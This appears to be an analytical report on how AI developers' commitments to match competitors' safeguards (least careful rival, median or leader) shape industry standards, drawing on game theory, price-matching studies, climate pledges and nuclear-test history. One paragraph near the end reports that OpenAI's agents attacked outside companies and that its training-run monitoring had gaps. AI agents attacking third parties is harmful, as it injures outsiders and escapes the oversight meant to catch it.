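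*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) illustrates the problem with two people planning a holiday. If each will go exactly when the other goes, either both go or neither does. If one will go exactly when the other goes, but the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no outcome satisfies both conditions. A margin without defaults creates the second kind of problem. Five firms can't all be 5 points above their least careful rival, because the lowest firm has no rival below it.

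Bastianello and Ismail also prove that conditional promises may do little to determine what a larger group does. If contradictory promises lead to the worst result for everyone, any combination of actions by four or more players can be stable, because the players can choose promises that nobody can change alone without causing a contradiction.

In the five-firm model, defaults remove only part of the ambiguity. With the original defaults restored, the plain least-careful rule still allows any common level between 0 and 20. The firms end up at 20 because they start high and come down. If they had all started at 10, they could have stayed there under the rule.

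Combining a margin with defaults does better, since the only consistent set of levels is then 25, 25, 25, 25 and 20. It also lets the industry recover. If E gets new funding and raises its default to 70, the plain rule still lets everyone stay at 20, because each firm has rivals there. With the 5-point margin, a firm may be below its default only if it is at least 5 points above its lowest rival, so the levels climb by 5 points a round and settle at 55, 55, 55, 50 and 55. The recovery happens only if the permission to weaken expires when the rival improves, which a policy would have to state.

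Real clauses can also be circular, so that the same promises are consistent with more than one outcome. Suppose all five firms adopted a simplified version of Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures, in which each firm must reach 80 once all its rivals have. Only A has reached 80 today, so no firm would have to move. But if all five were at 80 or above, no firm could drop below 80 without breaking its promise.

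*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose between such outcomes. Each country passes a law that states how much it will do if others do enough. A formula finds the largest set of actions that satisfies every law, and those actions become binding. In one example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 satisfy all four offers. Doing nothing would satisfy them too, but the procedure selects the larger result. For the five developers, it would keep developer A at 90 and bring the other four up to 80.

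The procedure requires offers that never shrink when others do more. Some sensible safety rules fail this condition, such as tightening security when rivals are careless and might steal from the firm. The evidence that the procedure works comes only from theory and simulations. In a simple simulated climate game, learning agents that used it did significantly better than agents that couldn't negotiate, but fell short of the outcome the theory predicts. Heitzig and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm was too weak. Their simulations also assumed that everyone complied.

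Conditional promises must also be clear to the other parties. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that they can make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, which no unconditional promise by one side can do. But the parties must reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code. AI developers already publish their policies, but vague wording such as Anthropic's "overall risk reduction posture" only partly meets this requirement.

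Experiments give some idea of where people end up when nothing selects a level for them. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) analyses games that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran with paid participants, who repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7. In one version, with groups of 14 to 16, each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only 10 cents. In the first round, 31% of participants chose 7 and 2% chose 1, but the groups' choices fell towards 1 in later rounds.

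In the versions where earnings depended on the median, groups of nine settled at their first-round median, which was usually below the best one. When people had to bid for a place in the game, all eight groups reached the highest level within five rounds, apparently because participants could infer from the price that the others also expected to aim high. The comparison with AI is loose, since participants earned most by matching the group, while a developer may profit from undercutting it. But the results fit the five-firm model, in which a minimum rule lets the most timid member lower the level for everyone and a median rule preserves the starting point, good or bad.

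A minimum rule can still produce high commitments. *Price Carbon—I Will If You Will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which ten players with $10 each pledge money to a common pot, which a referee doubles and shares out equally. The referee makes everyone contribute the amount of the lowest pledge. If that is p dollars, each player ends up with 10 − p + 2p, or 10 + p, so even a selfish player has nothing to lose by pledging the full $10.

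Participants in Van Huyck's experiment earned less if they chose high effort when somebody else chose low. The referee protects a generous player from this by lowering everyone's contribution, and a downward clause protects a careful developer in much the same way. The careless player's incentive still differs, because the lowest pledger in the referee's game gains nothing from pledging low, whereas E may well profit from staying at 20. The five-firm model leaves out any deterrent effect of the others' threat to follow E.

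### What each design costs

Part of the cost of safeguards comes from spending more on them than competitors do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a firm that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. In the five-firm model, this disadvantage is the gap between a firm's level and the average level of its rivals:

gᵢ = xᵢ − (average of the other four levels).

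A's rivals average 50, so A's gap is 40 before it signs anything. The table shows how the gap changes if A alone adopts each clause, and if all five firms do. A negative gap means A is less careful than its average rival and so has a competitive advantage. The last column shows the largest gap each clause could create for a lone signatory exactly at the level the clause refers to, if its rivals could choose any levels between 0 and 100.

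| Clause | A's level, A alone | A's gap, A alone | A's level, all sign | A's gap, all sign | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to the most careful rival | 90 | 40 | 90 | 0 | 75 |
| Keep a floor of 60 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Fall to the median of all five | 60 | 10 | 60 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Fall to the median of one's rivals | 55 | 5 | 50 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Stay 5 above the least careful rival | 25 | −25 | 25 | 1.25 | 5 |
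| Fall to the least careful rival | 20 | −30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Under the four downward clauses, A's competitive position gets worse when the others sign, because they weaken their safeguards too. If A alone fell to E's level, it would gain a 30-point advantage over its average rival. If B, C and D then did the same, A would lose that advantage and all four firms would be left with weaker safeguards. A firm with a downward clause therefore does best if nobody copies it. Under the floor or the upward clause, the gap between A and its rivals shrinks when the others sign, so a firm that plans to make either promise has a reason to recruit its rivals first.

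The gap is zero whether all five firms are at 20 or all five are at 90, so competitive disadvantage gives the industry as a whole no reason to prefer the lower level. Every firm does pay more for staff and computing power at 90, and a small developer might not be able to afford that even if its rivals had to pay the same.

The five gaps always add up to zero, so any advantage one firm has comes at the expense of the others. E's gap today is −47.5, meaning it has the advantage of being 47.5 points below its rivals' average. A floor of 60 or a promise to match the leader would eliminate this advantage if everyone signed, so E has the most to lose from the designs that would improve its safeguards most. If E alone promised to match A, it would be worse off still, at 22.5 points above its rivals' average. If E alone adopted the floor, it would keep an advantage of 7.5 points.

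A floor puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when its rivals weaken their safeguards. If A alone had a floor of 60 and E fell from 20 to 10, A's gap would grow from 10 to 12.5. If all four rivals fell to 20, the gap would be 40. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that fixed risk thresholds offer consistency and clear benchmarks but could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The downward clauses would let A follow its rivals down, which would limit its gap but also remove the safeguards.

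### What the five-firm model leaves out

A firm's position in the race doesn't affect its choices in the model, but it may matter a great deal in reality. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed as their capabilities and their shared danger grow.

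The model also assumes firms keep their promises however much it hurts them. Williams and Freund think it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. If A's rivals would abandon a promise to reach 90 but keep a promise to reach 60, the less ambitious design would protect people better.

Perfect information is probably the least realistic assumption. GovAI warns that a company can rarely evaluate a competitor's model accurately or be confident that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and may wrongly conclude that relaxing its own would not add to the risk. Even a small error can grow when firms react to one another. If all five firms are at 20 under the plain least-careful rule and each underestimates its rivals by 5 points, they all fall to 15, then take one another to be at 10, and continue down to 0.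 A 5-point margin would exactly cancel an error of this size, and an absolute floor would not be affected by it.

In its own policy, Anthropic similarly expects its commitments about competitors to help prevent a race to the bottom only to the extent that other developers prioritise safety and "invest in legible demonstrations that they are doing so".

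## Can matching the least careful rival keep standards up?

In the five-firm model, a pledge to match the least careful rival pulled four firms down to the fifth's standard in one round. But the model took the fifth firm's low standard as given, and the pledge might stop a firm from lowering its standard in the first place. A firm that expects its rivals to match a lapse at once has no reason to lapse, because it would gain nothing.

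### How the threat works

The argument comes from the economics of pricing. Many shops promise to match any lower price customers find elsewhere. The promise can keep prices high, despite sounding competitive, because a competitor that cuts its price wins few customers from a shop that matches the cut. Salop's (1982) working paper *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, published in final form in 1986, explains the logic using an example of two fuel-additive makers that each choose a high or a low price.

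His illustrative numbers also apply to safety if a costly safeguard replaces the high price. The outcome that worries competition authorities would be welcome here, because safeguards protect the public, whereas high prices hurt customers. Each cell lists developer A's monthly profit first and developer B's second.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 100, 100 | −10, 140 |
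| A drops it | 140, −10 | 70, 70 |

If A drops the safeguard and B doesn't react, A earns 140 a month instead of 100. But B is now losing 10 a month and would earn 70 if it dropped its safeguard too, so A should expect B to follow, which would cut A's earnings to 70. Dropping the safeguard therefore earns A an extra 40 a month until B responds and costs it 30 a month afterwards.

Suppose the two firms' models sell for T months and B responds after L months. The lapse pays only if

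40L > 30(T − L), or L > 3T/7.

For a model that sells for 14 months, B has six months to respond before A's lapse becomes profitable. If B responds on the same day, A loses money from the start.

B would want to match A's lapse even without a promise, so a formal pledge mainly makes the response quicker and more certain. In Salop's example, a buyer who wants the lower price has to show the rival's offer to its current supplier, so the supplier learns of the price cut immediately. A court can also hold the supplier to its guarantee. If the guarantee has no escape clause, neither firm can undercut the other, and the only possible outcomes are 100 each and 70 each.

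A matching guarantee also makes it safer to go first. If both firms start out earning 70, the first to raise its price drops to −10 while the other earns 140 and has a strong reason to delay. With a guarantee, the first firm's customers keep paying the rival's low price until the rival raises its own. A developer could use a downward clause in the same way, by announcing a high standard but staying at its rival's level until the rival adopts the standard too. Some developers might then announce standards they would otherwise consider too risky.

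The threat works only if rivals detect lapses quickly and the firm tempted to lapse cares about what happens after they respond. A developer that expects to run out of money in three months will take an extra 40 a month and ignore the losses that would follow. A lasting head start also weakens the threat. If A's early release wins customers who never leave, A might still earn 110 a month after B matches it, so any delay in B's response makes the lapse worthwhile.

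Finally, the arrangement must include every important developer. If a third firm never intended to use the safeguard, A and B cannot change its mind by threatening to drop theirs. Carrying out the threat would only leave two more firms without the safeguard.

### Do price guarantees keep prices high?

Evidence from retailing suggests that the mechanism is real. Zhuo (2017), in *Do Low-Price Guarantees Guarantee Low Prices?*, compared Amazon's prices before and after the American chains Target and Best Buy promised to match them. The promises raised Amazon's prices by about six percentage points, and by more for items that had been cheap. Amazon had made no such promise, so its prices apparently rose because undercutting the two chains had become less profitable.

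In a second case, Shell introduced a price-matching guarantee for its loyalty-card holders in Germany on 27 May 2015. In the following weeks, petrol stations repeatedly tried to raise prices together, typically by 3 cents at around noon. In *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion*, Cabral, Dürr and colleagues (2021) tested whether the guarantee was responsible by comparing places with more and fewer Shell stations. The pattern fitted their model of collusion, and the effects were large enough to matter economically.

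Other evidence is more mixed. Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer studied tyre retailers, some of which promised to match or beat a competitor's lower price. Most pairs of prices involving a promise to match fitted the theory that guarantees discourage price cuts, but most pairs involving a promise to beat did not. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* argues that guarantees can increase competition because they encourage some customers to shop around. Bottasso, Robbiano and Marocco (2023), in *Price Matching in Online Retail*, point out that Zhuo's results also fit a simpler explanation, that shops raise prices for everyone and give the discount only to customers who ask for it.

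On balance, these studies make it plausible that a promise to match can discourage undercutting. But they come from markets with unusually favourable conditions, because anyone can read a price and customers gain by reporting a lower one.

### "I will if you will"

A similar idea appears in climate policy. MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, who devised the game in which a referee holds everyone to the lowest pledge, proposed in 2015 that countries commit to a common minimum price on carbon emissions. In the book *Global Carbon Pricing* (2017), Cramton, MacKay and colleagues develop the proposal and compare it to a speed limit. If drivers each chose their own limit, enforcing the limits would achieve nothing, because everyone would pick the speed they already wanted to drive. People accept a lower common limit because it also slows everyone else.

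*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports a laboratory test of the idea with 500 participants in Munich. In the main experiment, groups of four people with different budgets could invest in a shared project. For every unit anyone invested, two members gained 0.4 units each and the other two gained 0.6 and 0.8. A member who invested a unit alone therefore always lost money, although the group gained 2.2 units in total.

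Before investing, members chose whether to join a negotiation, and those who joined had three minutes to make proposals. The experiment compared three kinds of negotiation:

- **Individual:** Each member committed only to an investment of their own choosing.
- **Complex:** Members tried to agree on a full list that set a separate investment for each of them, and any member could veto it.
- **Uniform:** Each member proposed a minimum investment for everyone in the negotiation, and the lowest proposal applied to all of them.

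The uniform rule changes what a selfish member wants. If all four have joined and the member with the lowest proposal raises it by one unit, everyone invests one unit more. Even a member who gains only 0.4 from each unit the group invests then puts in 1 and gets back 1.6. With three members the return is 1.2, still a profit, but with two it is 0.8, a loss. The incentive to propose a high minimum therefore depends on how many people join.

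The table shows the results. Investments are averaged over all members, including those who stayed out of the negotiation, and given as a percentage of the level that would have been best for the group.

| Negotiation | Members who joined, binding agreements | Investment, binding agreements | Investment, non-binding agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Complex | 88% | 48% | 34% |
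| Uniform | 82% | 83% | 52% |

When all four members joined a uniform negotiation with binding agreements, they committed to 96% of the best level. Deadlock was the main problem in the complex negotiations, only 43% of which ended in an agreement. Those that succeeded averaged 87% of the best level.

The uniform rule did better than the alternatives even when members could break their promises without penalty. But members promised 78% of the best level and delivered only 52%, so enforcement still mattered a lot. The rule's advantage over complex negotiations depended on members differing from one another. In a separate experiment with four identical members, uniform negotiations produced 57% of the best level and complex ones 58%, probably because an equal split was the obvious agreement.

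These results support a minimum rule, but not quite the one in a downward clause. In the experiment, the lowest proposal became the minimum that everyone in the negotiation had to meet, at least when agreements were binding, whereas a downward clause requires nothing of the careless rival. People who refused to negotiate were also left out of the experiment's minimum, so they could not lower it for the others, but OpenAI's clause refers to any other frontier developer, including one that has never promised anything.

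Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that among 192 countries, some will always oppose an ambitious climate policy, so an agreement at the lowest common denominator would prevent any cooperation. They suggest starting with a club of major players such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan, then using trade measures and financial support to bring in others. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a pledge to match the least careful member of a named group, with some other way of dealing with firms outside it.

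### The nuclear test moratorium

The history of nuclear testing is less encouraging. The United States held its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. The following month, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that stopped testing for nine months, allowed a limited number of tests after that, and prohibited all tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". This downward clause was anchored to the least careful rival, because one explosion by any other country would end the prohibition.

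If the clause was meant to deter other countries from testing, it failed. India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, which ended the legal prohibition on American tests, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. These countries had their own reasons to show that they had a working bomb. An American test in response would not have taken away what they gained by doing so, so the threat of one gave them little reason to hold back.

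An earlier promise had a similar result. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the American moratorium on nuclear testing, but said he would prepare to resume testing if another country held a test. China tested a weapon that October. Clinton ordered the preparations but never held a test, and he kept the moratorium even after France resumed testing in 1995.

The United States had its own reasons to keep its moratorium on nuclear testing, so it did not resume when other countries tested, even once US law allowed it to. It had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, far more than China, India or Pakistan, and could maintain its weapons with simulations and smaller experiments. A new round of testing would have helped other countries catch up.

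On 30 October 2025, President Trump said he had instructed the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes. It wasn't clear what he wanted to match. Only North Korea had openly carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998, although Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November, President Putin nonetheless told Russian officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests.

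In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the organisation that runs the international monitoring network said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time. A promise to match rivals can therefore become a reason to escalate when countries disagree about what the rivals did. Russia's response also shows how other countries can see a threat to match as a lapse that they need to match in turn.

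### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Some lapses by AI developers would come to light quickly. Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test whether it refuses dangerous requests, and they may find a missing filter within days. It is much harder for them to see how well a company secures its model weights, monitors its training or tests models it uses only internally.

The lapses that save a company the most may be among the hardest to see. In August 2026, OpenAI described how it had strengthened its safeguards after its agents attacked outside companies. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models themselves used. A rival that quietly skipped such monitoring could save a similar share, and its customers would probably never notice.

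Developers probably care how their rivals respond, because they compete for many of the same customers and researchers. But the threat that rivals will match a lapse is weakest against firms with little to lose. A company that has fallen far behind may consider a lapse its only chance to catch up, as the AI race experiment suggests. A company that saves two months by skipping tests may also still be ahead after its rivals skip theirs.

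The threat to match a rival's lower standards may also not restrain some important firms. A company that lets anyone download its models, for instance, may care little whether OpenAI relaxes its filters. Developers that have never adopted comparable safeguards are already at the low level, so the threat comes too late to stop them from dropping to it.

Unlike a shop that matches a lower price, which helps its customers, a developer that matches a rival's lapse also puts the public and its own business at risk. The more a company cares about safety, the less believable its threat to match becomes. Salop describes a similar problem for a seller that must charge all its customers the same price. If a rival offers discounts to only a few of them, the seller earns 80 by tolerating this and 60 by cutting its price for everyone, so it tolerates the discounts. A careful developer may likewise prefer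 to tolerate a rival's small lapse.

For these reasons, deterrence seems most promising for visible safeguards that a few closely matched firms all use already. It offers little protection against hidden lapses or a firm that never joined.

### Does OpenAI's margin weaken the threat?

The closest parallel in retailing to OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival is a guarantee that lets a shop charge slightly more than its cheapest competitor. Pollak (2017), in *Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, studied these guarantees after they appeared in the German petrol market. In his model, the guarantees could still keep prices high if the first firm to set its price offered one with a small enough markup.

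A similar limit follows from the two-firm example. Suppose OpenAI and a rival both keep their safeguards at 80 out of 100, and the rival drops to 20. The rival earns 140 a month if OpenAI stays at 80 and 70 if OpenAI also drops to 20. If the rival's profit changes evenly between these points and OpenAI keeps a 5-point margin, OpenAI can drop to 25, which leaves the rival with about 76, still well below the 100 it earned before the lapse. With a margin above about 26 points, the rival would earn more than 100, so the threat would fail to deter the lapse even if OpenAI responded immediately.

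A small margin therefore only slightly weakens the threat against a large lapse. For a model that sells for 14 months, the margin cuts the time OpenAI has to respond from six months to a little over five.

A small lapse, by contrast, gives OpenAI no room to lower its safeguards. If the rival drops from 80 to 76, a 5-point margin would require OpenAI to be at 81 or above after any adjustment. The rival can therefore keep its small advantage indefinitely. The margin protects the public from small reductions by OpenAI, but it also removes any threat against small reductions by others.

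The other conditions in OpenAI's clause probably weaken the threat more. Confirming a lapse takes time, and even when all the conditions are met, OpenAI says only that it "could" make an adjustment. A rival that reads the framework has little reason to expect a quick and certain response. These conditions make sense if the aim is to limit the damage from a reduction, and OpenAI does not claim that the clause will deter anyone.

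Developers could deter lapses with financial penalties instead of threatening to weaken their own safeguards. In one of Salop's examples, each seller agrees to pay an outside party 50 if it cuts its price and its rival does not. A firm that cuts its price alone then earns 90 instead of 140, which is less than the 100 it earns when neither cuts. AI developers could sign similar contracts with an outside body and forfeit money if they dropped a safeguard that their rivals kept. The rivals could then keep their safeguards in place. Someone would still have to detect the lapse, and the penalty would have to exceed what the firm gained from it.

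## What happens when the anchor is the industry median?

A developer that promises to match the industry median follows the rival in the middle of the field, so no single company controls its standard. As in the five-firm model, the median stays the same if the least careful firm drops its last safeguard or the most careful firm doubles its safety spending. The median is also easy to defend as affordable, because at least half of the field already does as much or more.

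The median only describes what companies do, and they may all be doing too little. With five to ten developers, the median also depends heavily on which companies are included.

### What the typical developer does now

Most published safety frameworks have similar elements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Even the least common element, testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities, appears in seven of the twelve. Six companies include all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42.

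The typical company promises little under these headings. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median was 6% for processes to keep models under control and 0% for having a dedicated risk executive. A company that copied the industry's best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

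The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers conduct as well as promises. Seven experts graded nine developers on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The median developer was Z.ai, a Chinese company, which scored 0.88, a D−. Z.ai has no published safety framework, and the institute attributes the score largely to Chinese regulation.

Five of the nine companies have published a framework, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Almost none obtain a genuinely independent review of their safety evaluations. None ran human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the models the institute assessed. A pledge to match the median would require none of the last three practices.

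No developer appears to have tied its safety commitments to the industry median. GovAI identified six companies whose frameworks took competitors' models into account in October 2025, and none of the terms it describes uses a median. Google DeepMind came closest in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether organisations "across the field" adopted similar ones, without specifying how many would be enough. It removed that line in September. The new version allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security, which is closer to following the least careful rival.

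The median may be unpopular partly because it takes more evidence to apply. A developer needs to know about most of the field to follow the median, but only about one company to invoke a careless rival.

### Who counts as the industry?

The institute's scores show how much the median depends on the reference group. The table compares the July 2026 scores with those from the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

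| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |
| **Median** | **1.15** | **0.88** |

The median fell by about 0.27, mostly because the institute added Mistral, a French company that came last. Without Mistral, the July median would have been 1.10. The institute's selection rules call for at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. A developer that had pledged to match the median could have lowered its standard because of this geographic requirement.

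Companies can also leave the group. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though none of DeepSeek's models were among the ten most capable at the time of selection. The next table shows the July median for different groups.

| Reference group | Median score |
|---|---|
| All nine developers | 0.88 |
| Without Mistral | 1.10 |
| Without Mistral and DeepSeek | 1.32 |
| The five with published safety frameworks | 2.01 |

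The median ranges from a D− to a C across these rows, even though every company's safeguards stay the same. One new company would usually barely change the median in a field of 100, but it can change it a lot in a field of nine, where neighbouring scores can be as far apart as Meta's and Google DeepMind's are here. A developer that can choose which companies to include can therefore largely choose the standard it has to meet. To prevent this, a pledge would have to name the companies that count and state what happens when one joins or leaves.

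### When a whole industry lags

Defining the group precisely doesn't help if most of its members are careless. American courts faced this problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1932. In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off the New Jersey coast. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers, which could have picked up warnings of the storm.

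The tugs' owner was following normal practice. In the Second Circuit's appeal opinion, Judge Learned Hand noted that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the others relied on whatever sets their crews happened to own. But an adequate radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and plainly useful. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but held that it is never the legal measure of prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

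A tug company that had pledged to match the industry median would not have needed to carry a radio. Published whistleblower policies may be a modern equivalent of the radio. They are easy to publish, but only two of the nine developers have done so, so a company that follows the median doesn't have to publish one.

Courts are reluctant to override an industry's judgement. In a later case about a cargo ship without watertight compartments, a court cited the tugboat ruling but declined to require more than the accepted standard. It noted that only property was at stake and that passenger ships might be different. The worst risks from AI involve lives, so they look more like the risks on passenger ships. But a court usually acts only after someone has been harmed and has sued, and a voluntary pledge has no judge to rule that the whole industry's standard is too low.

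Developers can also become less careful at the same time. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models become too dangerous. These are four of the five graded companies that have published frameworks. If the fifth, xAI, had promised to match the median of that group, the weaker pledges would have lowered the standard it had to meet.

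### Would developers compete to be above average?

The median might rise over time if no company wanted to be seen in the bottom half. Some economists think this happened with chief executives' pay, which boards often set by looking at a peer group of similar companies. Bizjak, Lemmon and Naveen (2008), in *Does the Use of Peer Groups Contribute to Higher Pay and Less Efficient Compensation?*, found that the practice was widespread and significantly affected pay. In a sample of 100 large American companies' reports for 1997, 96 mentioned using peer groups or benchmarking, and the vast majority of those with peer groups aimed for the median or higher.

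*CEO Pay and the Lake Wobegon Effect* (Hayes and Schaefer, 2009), whose title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average, offers one explanation for rising CEO pay. In its model, investors can't directly see how valuable a chief executive is to a company and may treat high pay as a sign of quality, which can lead boards to pay too much. An earlier version (Schaefer and Hayes, 2007) quotes Edward Woolard, a former head of DuPont, as saying that "most boards want their CEO to be in the top half".

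This result is theoretical, and the data are inconclusive. Bizjak and colleagues concluded that companies use peer groups mainly to pay enough to keep good executives, not to let chief executives enrich themselves. By contrast, DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky (2010), in *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay*, argue that excessive raises for a few executives each year spread to other companies through peer groups.

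The exact target also matters, because a pledge to match the median can lift the firms at the bottom, but a lasting rise requires companies to aim above it. If the developers in the five-firm model, at 90, 70, 60, 50 and 20, all promised to be at or above the median, the bottom two would rise to 60 and the process would stop. If each instead aimed to be 5 points above the median, the bottom three would rise to 65. The median would then be 65, so they would aim for 70, and the process would continue to the top of the scale.

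So far there is little sign that AI developers are improving their safety practices to reach the top half. Of the eight developers that the institute graded in both editions, only Meta improved. The comparison is imperfect because the institute added measures of safety incidents and military use in 2026, which may have lowered some scores. Still, if developers generally wanted to be in the top half, more than one should have improved.

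Executive pay is also much better suited to this kind of competition than safeguards are. Large American companies have to disclose it, and a raise benefits an executive who has influence over the board. Safeguards are harder to see, and much of their benefit goes to outsiders. However, public rankings could make developers care more about their position. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to rankings, particularly when recruitment or relations with regulators are at stake.

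But a company can improve its position by publishing better policies without becoming safer. On 16 of the 65 criteria in the same study, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Competition to be above average would therefore probably improve published policies more than hidden safeguards.

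### Voting on a common standard

A median can also come from a vote. In *Voting on Prices vs. Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly*, Weitzman (2016) imagines an assembly that sets a single global carbon price by majority rule. Each country would keep the revenue it raised. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* makes a related proposal for a binding minimum price, which each country could implement by its own method, such as a tax or tradable permits.

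If each voter has a favourite price and likes other prices less the further they are from it, the median voter's favourite beats any alternative in a majority vote. Against a higher price, it wins the votes of the median voter and everyone who wanted a lower one, and the reverse holds against a lower price.

In *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman explains that the vote also changes what people want, because a voter who pays a higher price also gains from everyone else's cuts. The uniform rule had a similar effect in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment.

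The same logic would apply to AI developers. Suppose there are five, and each unit of safeguards at any one of them saves every developer 4. Each further unit costs a developer more than the last. For developer C, the first unit costs 2, the second 4, the third 6 and so on. Acting alone, C stops at 2 units, because a third would cost 6 and save it only 4. If C is voting on a level for everyone, each further unit saves it 20, because all five developers add one. C therefore favours a level of 10 units.

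| Developer | Cost of the nth unit | Units it chooses alone | Units it favours for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 4 | 20 |
| B | 1.25n | 3 | 16 |
| C | 2n | 2 | 10 |
| D | 2.5n | 1 | 8 |
| E | 4n | 1 | 5 |

A voluntary pledge to match the median commits a firm to what the typical firm already does, which here is 2 units. A majority vote would set the level at 10, because each firm would vote based on what it would accept if all the others had to do the same.

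The vote works only if those who lose it have to comply. Ten units would cost E 220 in total and save it 200, so E would rather have no safeguards anywhere than accept the result. E would quit a voluntary arrangement, but a government could make it comply.

It also matters who votes. In Weitzman's assembly, each person has one vote, so the people who suffer from climate change help set the price. Weitzman argues that the result would probably be close to the social cost of carbon, the damage an extra tonne of emissions does to the world. Five developers would count only their own losses, so if most of the harm from an AI accident fell on the public, even a binding vote would set the standard too low.

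## Does a promise to match the most careful firm pull everyone up?

A promise to match the most careful firm needs no vote, because when one company does better, everyone who made the promise must follow. In the five-firm model, it brought all five developers up to 90. But it could also leave a firm that signed alone further above its average rival than any other design would, so a company has good reason to limit it.

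The leader also makes it easier for others to follow. The first company to build a safeguard has to find out whether it works and whether customers will tolerate it. If it publishes what it learned, other companies can skip much of that work. Amodei describes this as part of a "Race to the Top", along with pressure from recruits, customers and the media. He thinks a careful company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it is also ahead in the field, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

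Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then chase the leader in both races, which is a bad trade if the leader's own safety practices are inadequate. Any promise to match the leader has this weakness. Stelling and colleagues gave even the best companies low scores, which suggests the weakness matters.

### What is left when a safeguard is expensive

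Anthropic's "general upleveling" promise applies only if Anthropic could add a competitor's better safeguard at comparable or lower effort or cost, and it doesn't oblige the company to delay anything.

The cost limit matters most for safeguards that depend on what a company already owns. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. If it spent $200 million building new protection for model weights into that hardware, a company that rents much of its computing power might have to pay $600 million for the same protection. The second company would then have no duty to match Google. The limit matters less for software, because a company that trains a misuse filter by a published method will usually pay less than the company that invented the method.

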